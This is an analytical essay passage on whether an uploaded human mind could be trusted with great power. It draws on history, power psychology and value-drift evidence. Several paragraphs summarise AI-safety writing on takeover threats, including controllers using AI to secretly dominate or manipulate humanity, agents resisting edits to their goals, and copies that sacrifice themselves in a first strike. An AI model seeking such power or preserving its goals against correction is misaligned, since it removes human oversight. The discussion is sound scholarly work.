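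The remedy had a side effect. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut them too, which they could do because the diplomats of 1987 had included a way to correct the treaty.

Biological pest control means releasing one species to attack another, and people used to do it recklessly. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads ignored most of the beetles, poisoned native predators and are still spreading. Specialists in weed control gradually adopted host testing, which became standard in the second half of the twentieth century. Before releasing an insect, they test whether it will eat other plants, starting with the weed's closest relatives and then trying more distant ones.

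In 2000, Robert Pemberton reviewed 117 organisms that had been established in the United States and the Caribbean to control weeds. Fifteen of them fed on native plants, but only one fed on a native plant unrelated to its target weed. The damage was therefore predictable to anyone who checked which native plants were related to the weed.

Tests could prevent harm only if the testers also cared about the species at risk. In the 1960s, they approved a weevil to control foreign thistles in North America despite evidence that it would also eat native thistles, which few people then valued. A cactus moth that cleared prickly pear from millions of hectares of Australian farmland did very little harm there, because Australia has no native cacti. People later released it in the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

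### Counting the attempts nobody remembers

Disasters are more likely to have books written about them than successes, such as an insect that ate only the weed it was supposed to eat. Scott says in his subtitle that he is writing about schemes that failed. Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol is part of a European Environment Agency collection called *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in another chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, that most of the collection's cases are warnings that people failed to act on. Anyone who read only those cases would think that critics were nearly always right.

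In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 supposed examples of the opposite mistake, regulators acting on a false alarm, and accepted only four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had used questionable criteria and labelled many very uncertain risks as real. The 88 were also examples that somebody had complained about, not a random sample, so the study can't show how often a warning turns out to be wrong, and neither can the famous disasters.

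Records that include every attempt are more useful. In 2014 David Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 species released around the world to control weeds. More than 99 percent had caused no known significant harm to other plants. The cactus moth and the thistle weevil had done the most damage. Results are less reassuring for insects released to control other insects, which specialists long tested less thoroughly. In 1997 Bradford Hawkins and Paul Marino found that 16 percent of the 313 parasitic species introduced to North America had been recorded attacking native insects. Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued in 1996 that a lack of known harm may also mean that nobody looked for it.

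Small risks also add up over many releases. If two in 512 releases do serious damage, the chance that at least one of 100 similar releases will do so is 1 − (510/512)¹⁰⁰, or about 32 percent.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from dams to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5 percent met their targets for cost and time, and only 0.5 percent met their targets for benefits as well.

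These figures are evidence of overconfidence much more than of catastrophe, because a bridge that is late and over budget can still be used. They also leave out most side effects. But they show that some kinds of project are far more predictable than others. On average, solar power projects cost about 1 percent more than planned, nuclear power stations 120 percent more and Olympic Games 157 percent more. The builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and learn as they go. A host city usually stages the Olympics only once in a generation, and an upload that redesigned an economy or ended ageing would be attempting something that nobody had done before.

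These records suggest that large undertakings rarely go as planned but that most do no great harm. They give no reason to expect a powerful upload's typical project to be a disaster. They are much less useful for estimating how much harm its worst project could do, because nobody in the data had the power to do something that others could not stop.

### What stopped the damage

In the three cases where the harm lasted for years, warnings and reversals came at very different speeds:

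| | Large-scale action began | First clear warning | Reversal began |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol** | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s |
| **CFCs** | 1930s | 1974 | 1978, with an American ban on most CFC spray cans |
| **Killing sparrows** | 1958 | Before the campaign | 1960 |

Mao reversed course fastest because, as a dictator, he could end the campaign against sparrows with one decision, whereas American regulators spent decades arguing with the oil and lead industries. An upload with great power could presumably stop its own projects at least as quickly, which is a real point in favour of concentrated power. But stopping quickly does little good if the damage happens even faster, and two years had been long enough to wipe out the sparrows in most of China.

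In other cases, slow spread gave people time to respond. CFCs built up over decades, so scientists could detect the damage and governments could close the factories while most of the ozone was still there. Smallpox teams worked country by country and could learn from their mistakes. An upload could choose to work at that pace. This would be harder if its project were a design or a piece of software, because these can reach the whole world in a day and closing factories would not recall them.

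Outsiders found the problem almost every time. Patterson was dating rocks, and the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Neither worked for the companies concerned or needed their permission. A thousand copies of one upload would not replace such people, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

Human critics could still help an upload if it waited for them and was willing to lose the argument. But to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a week-long review would feel like 19 years. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people learn to reflect well on their values largely by dealing with other people, which someone with total power can avoid. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925 because they had lost the public's confidence, and the signatories of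 the Montreal Protocol answered to voters and to one another. Mao was free to ignore Zhu Xi, who had only evidence to persuade him with.

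## How power affects judgement and concern for others

A kind person who was as free as Mao to ignore advice might keep taking it. That would depend on what makes people kind, and on whether it still makes them kind once they no longer need anyone.

### The wish to deserve approval

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward. When you and a friend are talking and paying attention to each other, you feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed. Your brain extends this to people who aren't there, so that just imagining what your friend would think feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

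The drive makes people seek credit, dodge blame, adopt the norms of people they admire, and take pride in following those norms even when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it obeying a rule. The robot would learn to make sure its owner saw it obeying rules, and would break them when he looked away. A person's brain rewards and punishes thoughts as well as actions, so someone only planning to cheat may already feel ashamed.

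Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people treat following and enforcing norms as an end in itself, and that most of the rest are sociopaths, who have little or no Approval Reward. He argues that institutions depend on the 99 percent. A government can appoint auditors to catch judges who take bribes, but this won't help if the auditors take bribes too.

Byrnes's account of the drive is still a hypothesis. He traces it to small groups of brain cells that neuroscientists have not yet identified. One reader complained that a drive broad enough to explain saving up for a car could explain nearly anything.

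If Byrnes is right, a faithful upload would inherit the drive for approval and would at first care what its friends thought. But people only want approval from those they take seriously. Another reader pointed out that nobody cares whether birds approve of their lunch. A third said they had been too selfless until they replaced the imaginary person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they had chosen. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them.

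That is one anonymous report, but powerful people can more easily replace the people whose approval they seek, because they can hire new ones. Byrnes has suggested that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because flattery is pleasant, and that their subordinates flatter them more because an important person's approval is especially rewarding. An upload with great power could therefore want approval as much as it did before and still get plenty of it however it behaved.

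### Kindness between equals

A common objection to relying on human kindness is that it evolved among people of roughly equal power and may be stable only among them. Selfish people often have good reason to treat their equals well. Suppose two neighbours trade every week, and each gains 3 if both deal fairly. If one cheats, he gains 5 that week, but the other stops trusting him, so he gains only 1 in each later week. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another week, his expected total is:

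- **Dealing fairly:** 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30
- **Cheating an equal:** 5 + (0.9 × 1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 14
- **Cheating someone who can't retaliate:** 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50

A selfish man would therefore deal fairly with an equal and cheat somebody who was at his mercy.

One AI safety researcher answered the objection by comparing it to games in which trusting people do badly if others exploit them. That makes power less of a threat to kindness than it first appears, because someone whom nobody can cheat can safely be generous. Another participant took the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social instincts are not very stable as people become more capable. He suggested using simulations to find the limits of that stability, although the results would depend heavily on what the programmers assumed about people's motives.

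A better reply is that the game explains why kindness might have evolved, not why a particular person is kind. Hunters needed their neighbours' goodwill because they sometimes came home with nothing. But evolution seems to have made people want approval for its own sake, perhaps because they are poor at planning. Byrnes compares this with pain. People with leprosy who can't feel injuries are often careless about them, even though they know the consequences. Such a drive can outlast its usefulness, just as people still crave sugar where food is plentiful.

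Byrnes has also debated this question with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. Ordinary liars always run some risk of being caught, but someone with enough power would not, so imagining it might affect them less.

The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right. So he seems to care mainly about being honest, which doesn't require an audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't bully either into approving.

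The pessimist replies that people do start to behave irrationally or badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. Lee governed Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. He is a debatable example because his government held some opponents for years without trial, and because he still had elections to win and larger neighbours to worry about.

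Byrnes tentatively concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. In a reply to a reader, he also called powerful people "much-more-than-zero scary".

### Confidence and advice

Psychologists have tested some of this by giving people a little power, or making them feel powerful, and observing how they behave. The findings about judgement matter even for an upload that always stays kind.

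*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, 208 people who were about to start a business degree, and who had an average of seven people reporting to them at work, rated their own power and confidence. Their colleagues rated how readily they took advice. In the second, participants rated their own power and confidence, then did a task in which they could use advice. In the last two, the researchers varied the participants' power, so that any difference would not simply reflect the kind of person who becomes powerful.

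In all four studies, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the fourth, their final answers were also less accurate. The opposite result was plausible, because earlier research had suggested that power helps people concentrate on information that serves their goals, and good advice serves the goal of getting the right answer.

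Ignoring advice is costly because two people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose a waterfall is 50 metres high. If you guess 40 and your adviser guesses 70, the average is 55, which is closer than either guess. More generally, suppose that you and your adviser are equally accurate, with independent errors and no consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If you give the advice a weight of w and your own guess a weight of 1 − w, your typical error is multiplied by:

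√((1 − w)² + w²)

Giving both guesses equal weight reduces the error by 29 percent. Giving the advice a weight of only 0.1 reduces it by 9 percent.

In five experiments published in 2012, Nathanael Fast and colleagues found that people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions, which cost them money. In three of the experiments, the researchers made participants feel powerful by having them write about a time when they had power over someone. In a fourth they measured how much power people had at work, and in a fifth they assigned people to more or less powerful roles. But the effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent in the area where they had power.

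Even an upload of good character could be affected in these ways. It might care about people as much as ever but stop listening to them, and its foresight would get worse just as its mistakes were becoming harder to undo. The last of Fast's experiments suggests a partial protection, since an upload that remembered how little it knew might stay open to advice. Remembering this would become harder after a long run of successes.

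### Selfishness and generosity

In an influential 2003 theory, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson argued that powerful people notice rewards more and act more readily on their impulses because they can usually get what they want without interference. People without power face more threats, so they watch others carefully and hold back. They also predicted that power would change people less when those people have to answer for their actions.

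One of the theory's best-known illustrations is an unpublished experiment from Keltner's laboratory. Researchers put students in groups of three and made one student in each group the judge of the other two. Later they brought each group a plate of five cookies. The judges were more likely than the others to take a second cookie, and they ate more messily.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues studied more serious misconduct in 2015. They made some participants leaders, who alone decided how much money they and their followers would receive. A leader could help the whole group, or earn more for themselves by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In the first study, which had 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

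The second study had 240 participants and tracked leaders' decisions over time. Leaders with higher honesty scores behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effects of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst. This weakens the case for choosing an honest person and then leaving them unsupervised, although the game can't show whether the leaders' values changed or whether they gave in to a temptation they had never faced.

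In a 2012 study, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues surveyed 173 working adults and measured their moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair and generous is to their sense of who they are. Those who felt more powerful behaved more selfishly if they had a weak moral identity and less selfishly if they had a strong one.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote about having power and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pot. More points gave them a better chance of winning $100, but the pot would run out if everyone took too many. On average, they took:

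| | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote about an ordinary day** | about 6.5 points | about 6.5 points |
| **Wrote about having power** | about 7.5 points | about 5.5 points |

Feeling powerful seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and students with a weak one less aware.

### How well the experiments hold up

Other researchers have repeated some experiments on power without getting the same results. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about either having power or lacking it, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Among those who wrote about having power, 33 percent drew the E so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. A decade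 later, a project called Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 people and found practically no effect.

A 2010 study of 42 people reported that "power poses", such as leaning back in a chair with both feet on the desk, made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015. The poses made people report feeling more powerful but did not change how much risk they took.

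Nobody seems to have repeated the studies of advice, leadership or moral identity on the scale of Many Labs 3. The findings about judgement are probably the most reliable, because two research teams got similar results using several methods. The moral identity experiment is weaker evidence because its result depends on power having opposite effects on two kinds of people, which is hard to establish with only 102 students.

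When a study compares people who remember having power with people who remember lacking it, any difference may come from the second group feeling powerless. DeCelles and colleagues avoided this problem by having the comparison group remember an ordinary day instead.

### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Bendahan's results fit the saying that power corrupts, while DeCelles's fit the view that power reveals people's existing character by letting them act on it. Choosing an upload carefully would offer more protection if the second view is right, because on the first view power could corrupt even a well-chosen upload.

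If power only reveals character, a thoroughly kind person would stay kind with great power and might do more good than before. The difficulty would be finding such a person and screening out dangerous candidates. Even the candidates might not know which group they were in, because someone who has never been able to read other people's private messages can't be sure they wouldn't.

If power corrupts, carefully choosing whom to upload would help at first but would not give lasting protection. The upload would probably get worse the longer it held power, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the equivalent of a thirty-year reign in 11 days.

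Both views could be partly right, but neither covers everything that might go wrong. A powerful person could remain unselfish while becoming more certain of what is good for everyone else. In the forum commenter's hive mind example, the creator wanted the best for people but didn't think their consent was needed. A student who leaves more points in the pot shows generosity, but not respect for other people's wishes.

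### Rulers with few checks

History seems to provide much stronger evidence that power corrupts. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff published a study of 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder followed 35 of them. Allowing for other causes, she found that such killing was about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies.

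But rulers are not a random sample of humanity, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power and to get it. Suppose 1 percent of people are ruthless, and they are 20 times as likely as anyone else to become dictators. The proportion of dictators who are ruthless would then be:

(20 × 1) ÷ (20 × 1 + 1 × 99) = 17 percent

Dictators would be 17 times as likely to be ruthless as the average person, even if power hadn't changed any of them.

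There is some evidence of such selection in ordinary government jobs. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid students according to the dice rolls they reported, and those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, however, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that honest students were more attracted to public service. Selection therefore depends on the setting. If a project uploaded someone who had never wanted power, the history of dictators might be a poor guide to how that person would behave.

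One way round this problem is to compare people who all sought power. In a 2014 paper, Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used the statements of wealth that candidates in Indian elections must publish. They reported that winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up. They also looked at very close elections, in which luck largely determines who wins, and concluded that holding office caused the difference. Office may have given politicians opportunities to gain wealth without changing their characters.

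Checks on power also affect how people use it. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen by lottery for an audit. In 2011 they reported that mayors who could run for re-election misused 27 percent less money than mayors who couldn't. This supports the objection about equal power, because the mayors held the same office but only some still had to please voters.

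A lack of checks also makes a ruler's personal qualities matter more. In a 2005 paper, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied economic growth after 57 national leaders died in office from accidents or natural causes. They found that growth often changed a lot after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but changed little after a democratic leader died. Some autocrats had evidently been much better for growth than others. A kind upload might turn out to be one of the better rulers, but if it ruled badly, people couldn't rely on its death to end its rule, as they can with a human autocrat.

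### Power that nobody has held

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further than this evidence. They imagine AI that could dominate humanity and does what its controllers want. The controllers could take over the world in secret, or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. "Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power," they write. Following Carlsmith, they also think many people would seize control of humanity if they could do it securely. An upload with great power would be in much the same position as the controllers, but might not need a separate AI.

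Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give no data for the claim, and the experiments don't show that everyone with enough power would abuse it. DeCelles's results suggest that power may even make some people more generous. But trusting somebody requires grounds for believing in advance that they will behave well. Even if most kind people would handle that much power well, nobody could point to a record of anyone who had.

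The experiments only weakly imitate such power. Participants typically had power over a few strangers for an hour or less, with small sums of money at stake. Some only recalled a time when they had power, and all knew that researchers were studying them. Predicting how an upload would act with power over eight billion people from the behaviour of Bendahan's leaders, who had a handful of followers, is mostly guesswork.

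The real effects could be smaller. A student who takes an extra point from a pot because it hardly matters might still be extremely careful with other people's lives. The effects could also be much larger, since small changes in confidence or selfishness might build up over years. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's theory gives another reason to expect larger effects, because an upload with great power would not have to answer to anybody.

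Even dictators have had much less power than an uploaded mind might have. The political scientist Milan Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that members of their own governments removed about two-thirds of them. Dictators therefore have to keep their generals and police chiefs loyal, and some of their cruelty comes from fear of these people. An upload that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to be afraid, so it might be less cruel than a dictator of similar character. But it would have no generals who could refuse its orders.

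## How life as software could change a person's values

Unlike a human ruler, an upload might have no body or ordinary company and might live far longer than a few decades, so its character could change for reasons unrelated to power. Value drift is any change over time in what a person cares about, whether or not their earlier self would have approved. Nobody has lived as software, so the nearest evidence comes from people whose brains, bodies or surroundings changed in unusual ways.

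### Errors in the copy

An upload's values could differ from the original person's from the moment it starts running. If the scan misses the strength of some connections, or programmers fill the gaps with averages from other brains, the result may be a slightly different person. Testers might not notice that the upload had stopped caring about people, which would be much less obvious than being unable to speak.

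People can lose concern for others while keeping much of the rest of their minds. This happens in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which often takes away sympathy and self-restraint early on, when memory is still fairly good. In a 2015 review of patients' records from a Californian memory clinic, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found that 37 percent of patients with this disease had broken the law while ill, for example by stealing or trespassing, compared with 8 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease.

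An upload with a similar fault might describe its childhood perfectly and recognise its family, but not care what happened to them. Scanning errors would probably be more scattered than the damage from this dementia, so they might not have the same effect. Even so, testers should check the upload's conscience as well as its memory. They would have to record the original's answers to moral questions before the scan, because current methods destroy the brain.

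### A missing or simulated body

A brain constantly receives signals about heartbeat, hunger, hormones and pain. Programmers would have to imitate these signals or leave them out. Someone who winces at another person's injury is partly reacting with their body, but nobody knows how much a person's kindness depends on these signals.

People with locked-in syndrome are awake but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 patients said they were happy. This suggests people can adapt to losing most of their control over their bodies, although unhappy patients may have been less likely to reply. But these patients still have hearts and hormones, and the survey measured happiness, not concern for others.

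A simulated body could also affect behaviour. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson reported that people bargained more aggressively over money in virtual reality when their characters were taller. Choosing one's own body for centuries could have a much larger effect, or the effect could soon wear off.

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, rejects the idea that an upload would become less greedy because it could have any simulated luxury without taking anything from anyone. Dictators rarely retire once they live in luxury. People also want security, admiration and the ability to make others behave as they think best, and they want good things for relatives who still live in the physical world.

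### Speed and isolation

If an upload running at 1,000 times human speed asked its mother a question and she took a minute to reply, the upload would wait about 17 subjective hours. A half-hour phone call with her would last three weeks for the upload, and her eight hours of sleep would last 11 months.

An upload running much faster than a human might still love someone living at human speed, but would find it hard to keep up an ordinary friendship with them. Friends are often the first to notice when somebody changes for the worse, so losing touch with them would make it harder to catch a gradual change in the upload's values.

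Studies of prolonged isolation give mixed results. In 2000, Henrik Andersen and colleagues reported that 28 percent of Danish prisoners awaiting trial in solitary confinement developed a psychiatric disorder in prison, compared with 15 percent of those who could mix with other prisoners. A Colorado study published in 2010 followed about 250 prisoners for a year and found that the mental health of most of those in solitary did not get worse, though critics strongly disputed its methods.

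People isolated in small groups cope better, but some do worse than others. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with delays added to their messages to imitate a trip to Mars. Two showed no signs of distress, while another reported symptoms of depression most weeks.

These studies mainly measured mental health, and a depressed or anxious person may be as kind as ever. Prisoners also suffer from being locked up, while an upload might have interesting work, a pleasant virtual home and the freedom to slow down. The 2025 uploading proposal says that an upload could go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it, but predicts that competent operators would avoid this.

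Running several uploads at the same speed could prevent loneliness. The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested placing emulated people in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with others to talk to. However, the group's values could still drift together. A critic of the idea said he would often rather trust people facing a problem than people reasoning about it from a safe distance.

### How much adults change

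The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied what happens when people move into a small community with different values. In the 1930s he surveyed the students at Bennington College, a new women's college in rural Vermont. Most came from wealthy conservative families, but many of their teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62 percent of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, compared with 15 percent of juniors and seniors.

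The change lasted. Newcomb and two colleagues surveyed the women again in 1984, and 73 percent preferred the Democratic candidate for president, compared with about a quarter of other women of similar age and education. Many had chosen husbands and friends who shared their views, which probably helped keep those views stable.

Adults' values usually change slowly. In 2016 Taciano Milfont and colleagues reported that the values of nearly 4,000 New Zealanders had changed little over three years. But people seem to underestimate how much they will change in the longer run. In a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than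 people ten years older remembered, which the researchers called the "end of history illusion". Some of the gap may come from faulty memories, since the study mostly compared different people instead of following the same people over time.

All this is weak evidence about uploads. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the three years the New Zealand study covered in about 26 hours. After a month, it would have lived as software for longer than most people live. Its brain also might not age, so its values might never settle as people's usually do.

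Short studies also can't measure change precisely enough. Imagine two uploads, one of which keeps 99 percent of its priorities each year and the other 99.99 percent, and suppose that neither ever regains what it loses:

| Kept each year | After 3 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99% | 90% |

These two would be very hard to tell apart with a survey after three years. Values may also move away from a fixed point and then return to it, in which case the losses would not build up like this.

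### Editing one's own mind

An upload that cares about other people has a good reason not to edit that concern away, because its future self would then do less for them. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a general tendency, since an agent is more likely to achieve any goal if its future versions share that goal. They also mention exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself unable to break promises so that others will trust it.

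This tendency protects against edits that the upload knows will change its values, but an edit can also have effects that nobody intended. Doctors treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in North America. Among those taking one class of these drugs, 17 percent had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 7 percent of the other patients.

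These problems often fade when doctors reduce the dose. An upload could do even better by restoring a saved copy of itself, if it still wanted to. Suppose guilt about a past decision kept it from working, so it turned the guilt down for a week. At the end of the week, it would have to decide whether to turn the guilt back up while feeling very little of it.

Outsiders could do the editing instead of the upload. One reader told Dearnaley that scientists with full access to an emulated brain might make it far more aligned than an unfamiliar AI. The reader admitted that experimenting on an enslaved, human-like mind would be dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. The scientists, rather than the upload, would then need to know which changes were improvements.

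### Selection among copies

The values of a population of uploads can change even if no individual upload's values do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how competition could cause this. An owner could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most productive as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could also test changes to the software this way. Most changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them work better.

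Suppose that 99 percent of copies stop to double-check for possible harm and 1 percent don't. Skipping the check makes a copy more productive, so its share of the next generation grows relative to the others by 5 percent. After n generations, the ratio of careless copies to careful ones is:

(1 ÷ 99) × 1.05ⁿ

The careless copies become the majority after about 94 generations. If a generation lasts one subjective month and the copies run at 1,000 times human speed, this takes less than three calendar days. It can happen even if the owner doesn't prefer carelessness or know about it.

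Shulman expects copying to push wages down to the cost of running the hardware, so that even a slightly less productive line of uploads could not earn enough to keep running. Competitors might then have to adopt changes that risk insanity or altered values. Bostrom (2004) similarly warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that unrestrained evolution could produce complex, intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating the forms of life worth caring about.

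Competition may also favour uploads that don't mind being deleted. Shulman calls a group of related copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. In his example, a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who value their own lives would see this as a disaster. A superorganism would regard its losses much like the routine deletion of copies, because it could soon replace them. It might also be less reluctant to risk the lives of ordinary people, whom nobody could replace.

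But the same technology could also stop drift. An owner could test a saved upload thoroughly, run copies of it briefly and replace them with fresh ones before their values changed. Shulman points out that such copies could staff a completely reliable police force, which might protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. He recommends choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads carefully, so that later ones inherit good values.

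The economist Robin Hanson thinks that Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of keeping copies alike. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies get better at different jobs by adapting to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He expects contracts and property rights to achieve most of the cooperation that Shulman attributes to shared values. For example, before making a copy, an upload could agree on how long that copy would run.

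Resetting copies also has a safety drawback. Returning a copy to its saved state every evening stops it from growing wiser through experience as well as from growing crueller. It could read notes about earlier mistakes, but its foresight would hardly improve while its power grew.

### The same values in a different world

An upload could be dangerous even if its values never changed. Dearnaley argues that people who expect uploads to be aligned because they have human values are confusing wanting what humans typically want with wanting other people to get what those people want. The second is love, and people need locks because they don't all feel it for each other. By Dearnaley's definition, a well-aligned agent has no selfish desires, and even very good parents fall short of that. Uploads would have the same conflicts as other people, but they could also run faster, copy themselves and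 improve themselves. He therefore thinks that uploading would be more dangerous than AI unless people had already built aligned AI to police the uploads.

His standard is too high for judging safety, because a kind person doesn't have to be an angel to avoid causing a catastrophe. His example of Stalin is also weak evidence about somebody chosen for kindness. But ordinary favouritism would matter much more in a powerful upload. A neighbour does no harm by putting her own children first, while an upload that did so when dividing up the world's resources could leave other families with very little. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, draw a similar distinction between a personal AI assistant, which may reasonably follow its owner's wishes, and a system that can shape humanity's whole future, which should not depend on any one person's preferences.

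Wei Dai worries that human values may not work in unfamiliar conditions. Software trained to recognise cows in fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and he suspects that moral judgement can fail in a similar way. If people gained a lot of power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might lead them to essentially random answers. He gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious evolve by accident. He asks whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, and whether it would matter if you saved it first, if you never intended to restart it, or if an identical copy were running elsewhere. An upload would face such questions about its own copies, and believing that murder is wrong would not settle them.

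One researcher replied to Wei Dai that people can recognise when they are confused and reason more carefully, and that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Another person trusted gut feelings more, because they can stop someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people. Wei Dai came to think that reasoning and gut feelings should check each other. But both can fail at the same time, especially when a person wants a particular answer.

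Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether anyone's values would suit other people if a very powerful agent pursued them to the extreme. He borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines in the San Francisco area, several of which share a track through the city before splitting, with one ending in Richmond and another far away in Warm Springs. It hardly matters which train you take until the lines split. Similarly, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will agree about most hospitals. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

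Some differences in values would do little harm. If Ann likes music slightly more than gardens and Bob slightly prefers gardens, Ann's ideal world would suit Bob nearly as well as his own. The greater danger is that Ann gives no weight to something Bob cares about, such as consent, because she would then sacrifice all of it for the smallest gain in anything she values.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the extreme version of this argument, in which nobody can trust even their own future self, who may have changed slightly after reading a book. He thinks many people would do far better with great power than an AI with an arbitrary goal, and he attributes much of the danger to giving any single agent that much power. His later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI developers should rely on systems that refuse to take dangerous actions instead of trying to build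 one with perfect long-term goals. A person with the same kind of restraint would be safer to upload than one with an ambitious plan for the world.

### Telling growth from drift

People change for good reasons too. Someone who gives up a prejudice after making new friends has grown, and would be sorry to change back. But people can also drift in ways their younger selves would regret, as when someone becomes rich and gradually stops caring about the poor. A safe upload would need to allow the first kind of change and prevent the second.

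The 2025 uploading proposal raises little concern about this, arguing that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. Its author still feels protective towards himself as he was 10 or 15 years ago. A sceptical commenter guessed that about 70 percent of this approval is a tautology, since people value what they value now, and that another 20 percent comes from justifying their decisions afterwards. By his guess, only 10 percent reflects changes that the earlier self would have accepted if asked. He could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone he would find horrifying.

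His percentages are guesses, but the tautology is a real difficulty, because an upload that examines its own values has to judge them with those same values. Someone who gave up a prejudice and someone who stopped caring about the poor may both sincerely feel that they now see things more clearly. Gradual change makes this worse, because the upload could approve of every year's change and still end up with values that its original would have hated.

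Outsiders don't necessarily judge a change in someone's values better than the person who changed. Many of the Bennington students' parents would have said the college had corrupted their daughters, while the daughters thought it had educated them. Dearnaley remarked in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

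Good arguments can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. Dale and Saad discuss the argument that evolution shaped human values to help people survive and reproduce, not to track moral truth. They compare this to learning that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. An upload with centuries to think might conclude that its special concern for its family, or for humans in general, is unjustified for the same reason. If it then gave up that concern, some philosophers would call this moral progress. Dale and Saad note that the argument is extremely controversial, and that an AI might change its values in response even if the argument is wrong.

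Operators could check whether an upload's values had changed for the worse using a test that people have never had. They could save a copy of the upload on its first day, wake the copy every so often and ask whether it approved of what the upload had become. If the copy were horrified, the operators would have good reason to stop and investigate. But the copy might also reject a real improvement because it hadn't had the experiences behind it. The later self could explain those experiences, but it would have centuries more practice at arguing, and the copy might agree only because of that advantage.

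## Whether greater intelligence would bring enough foresight

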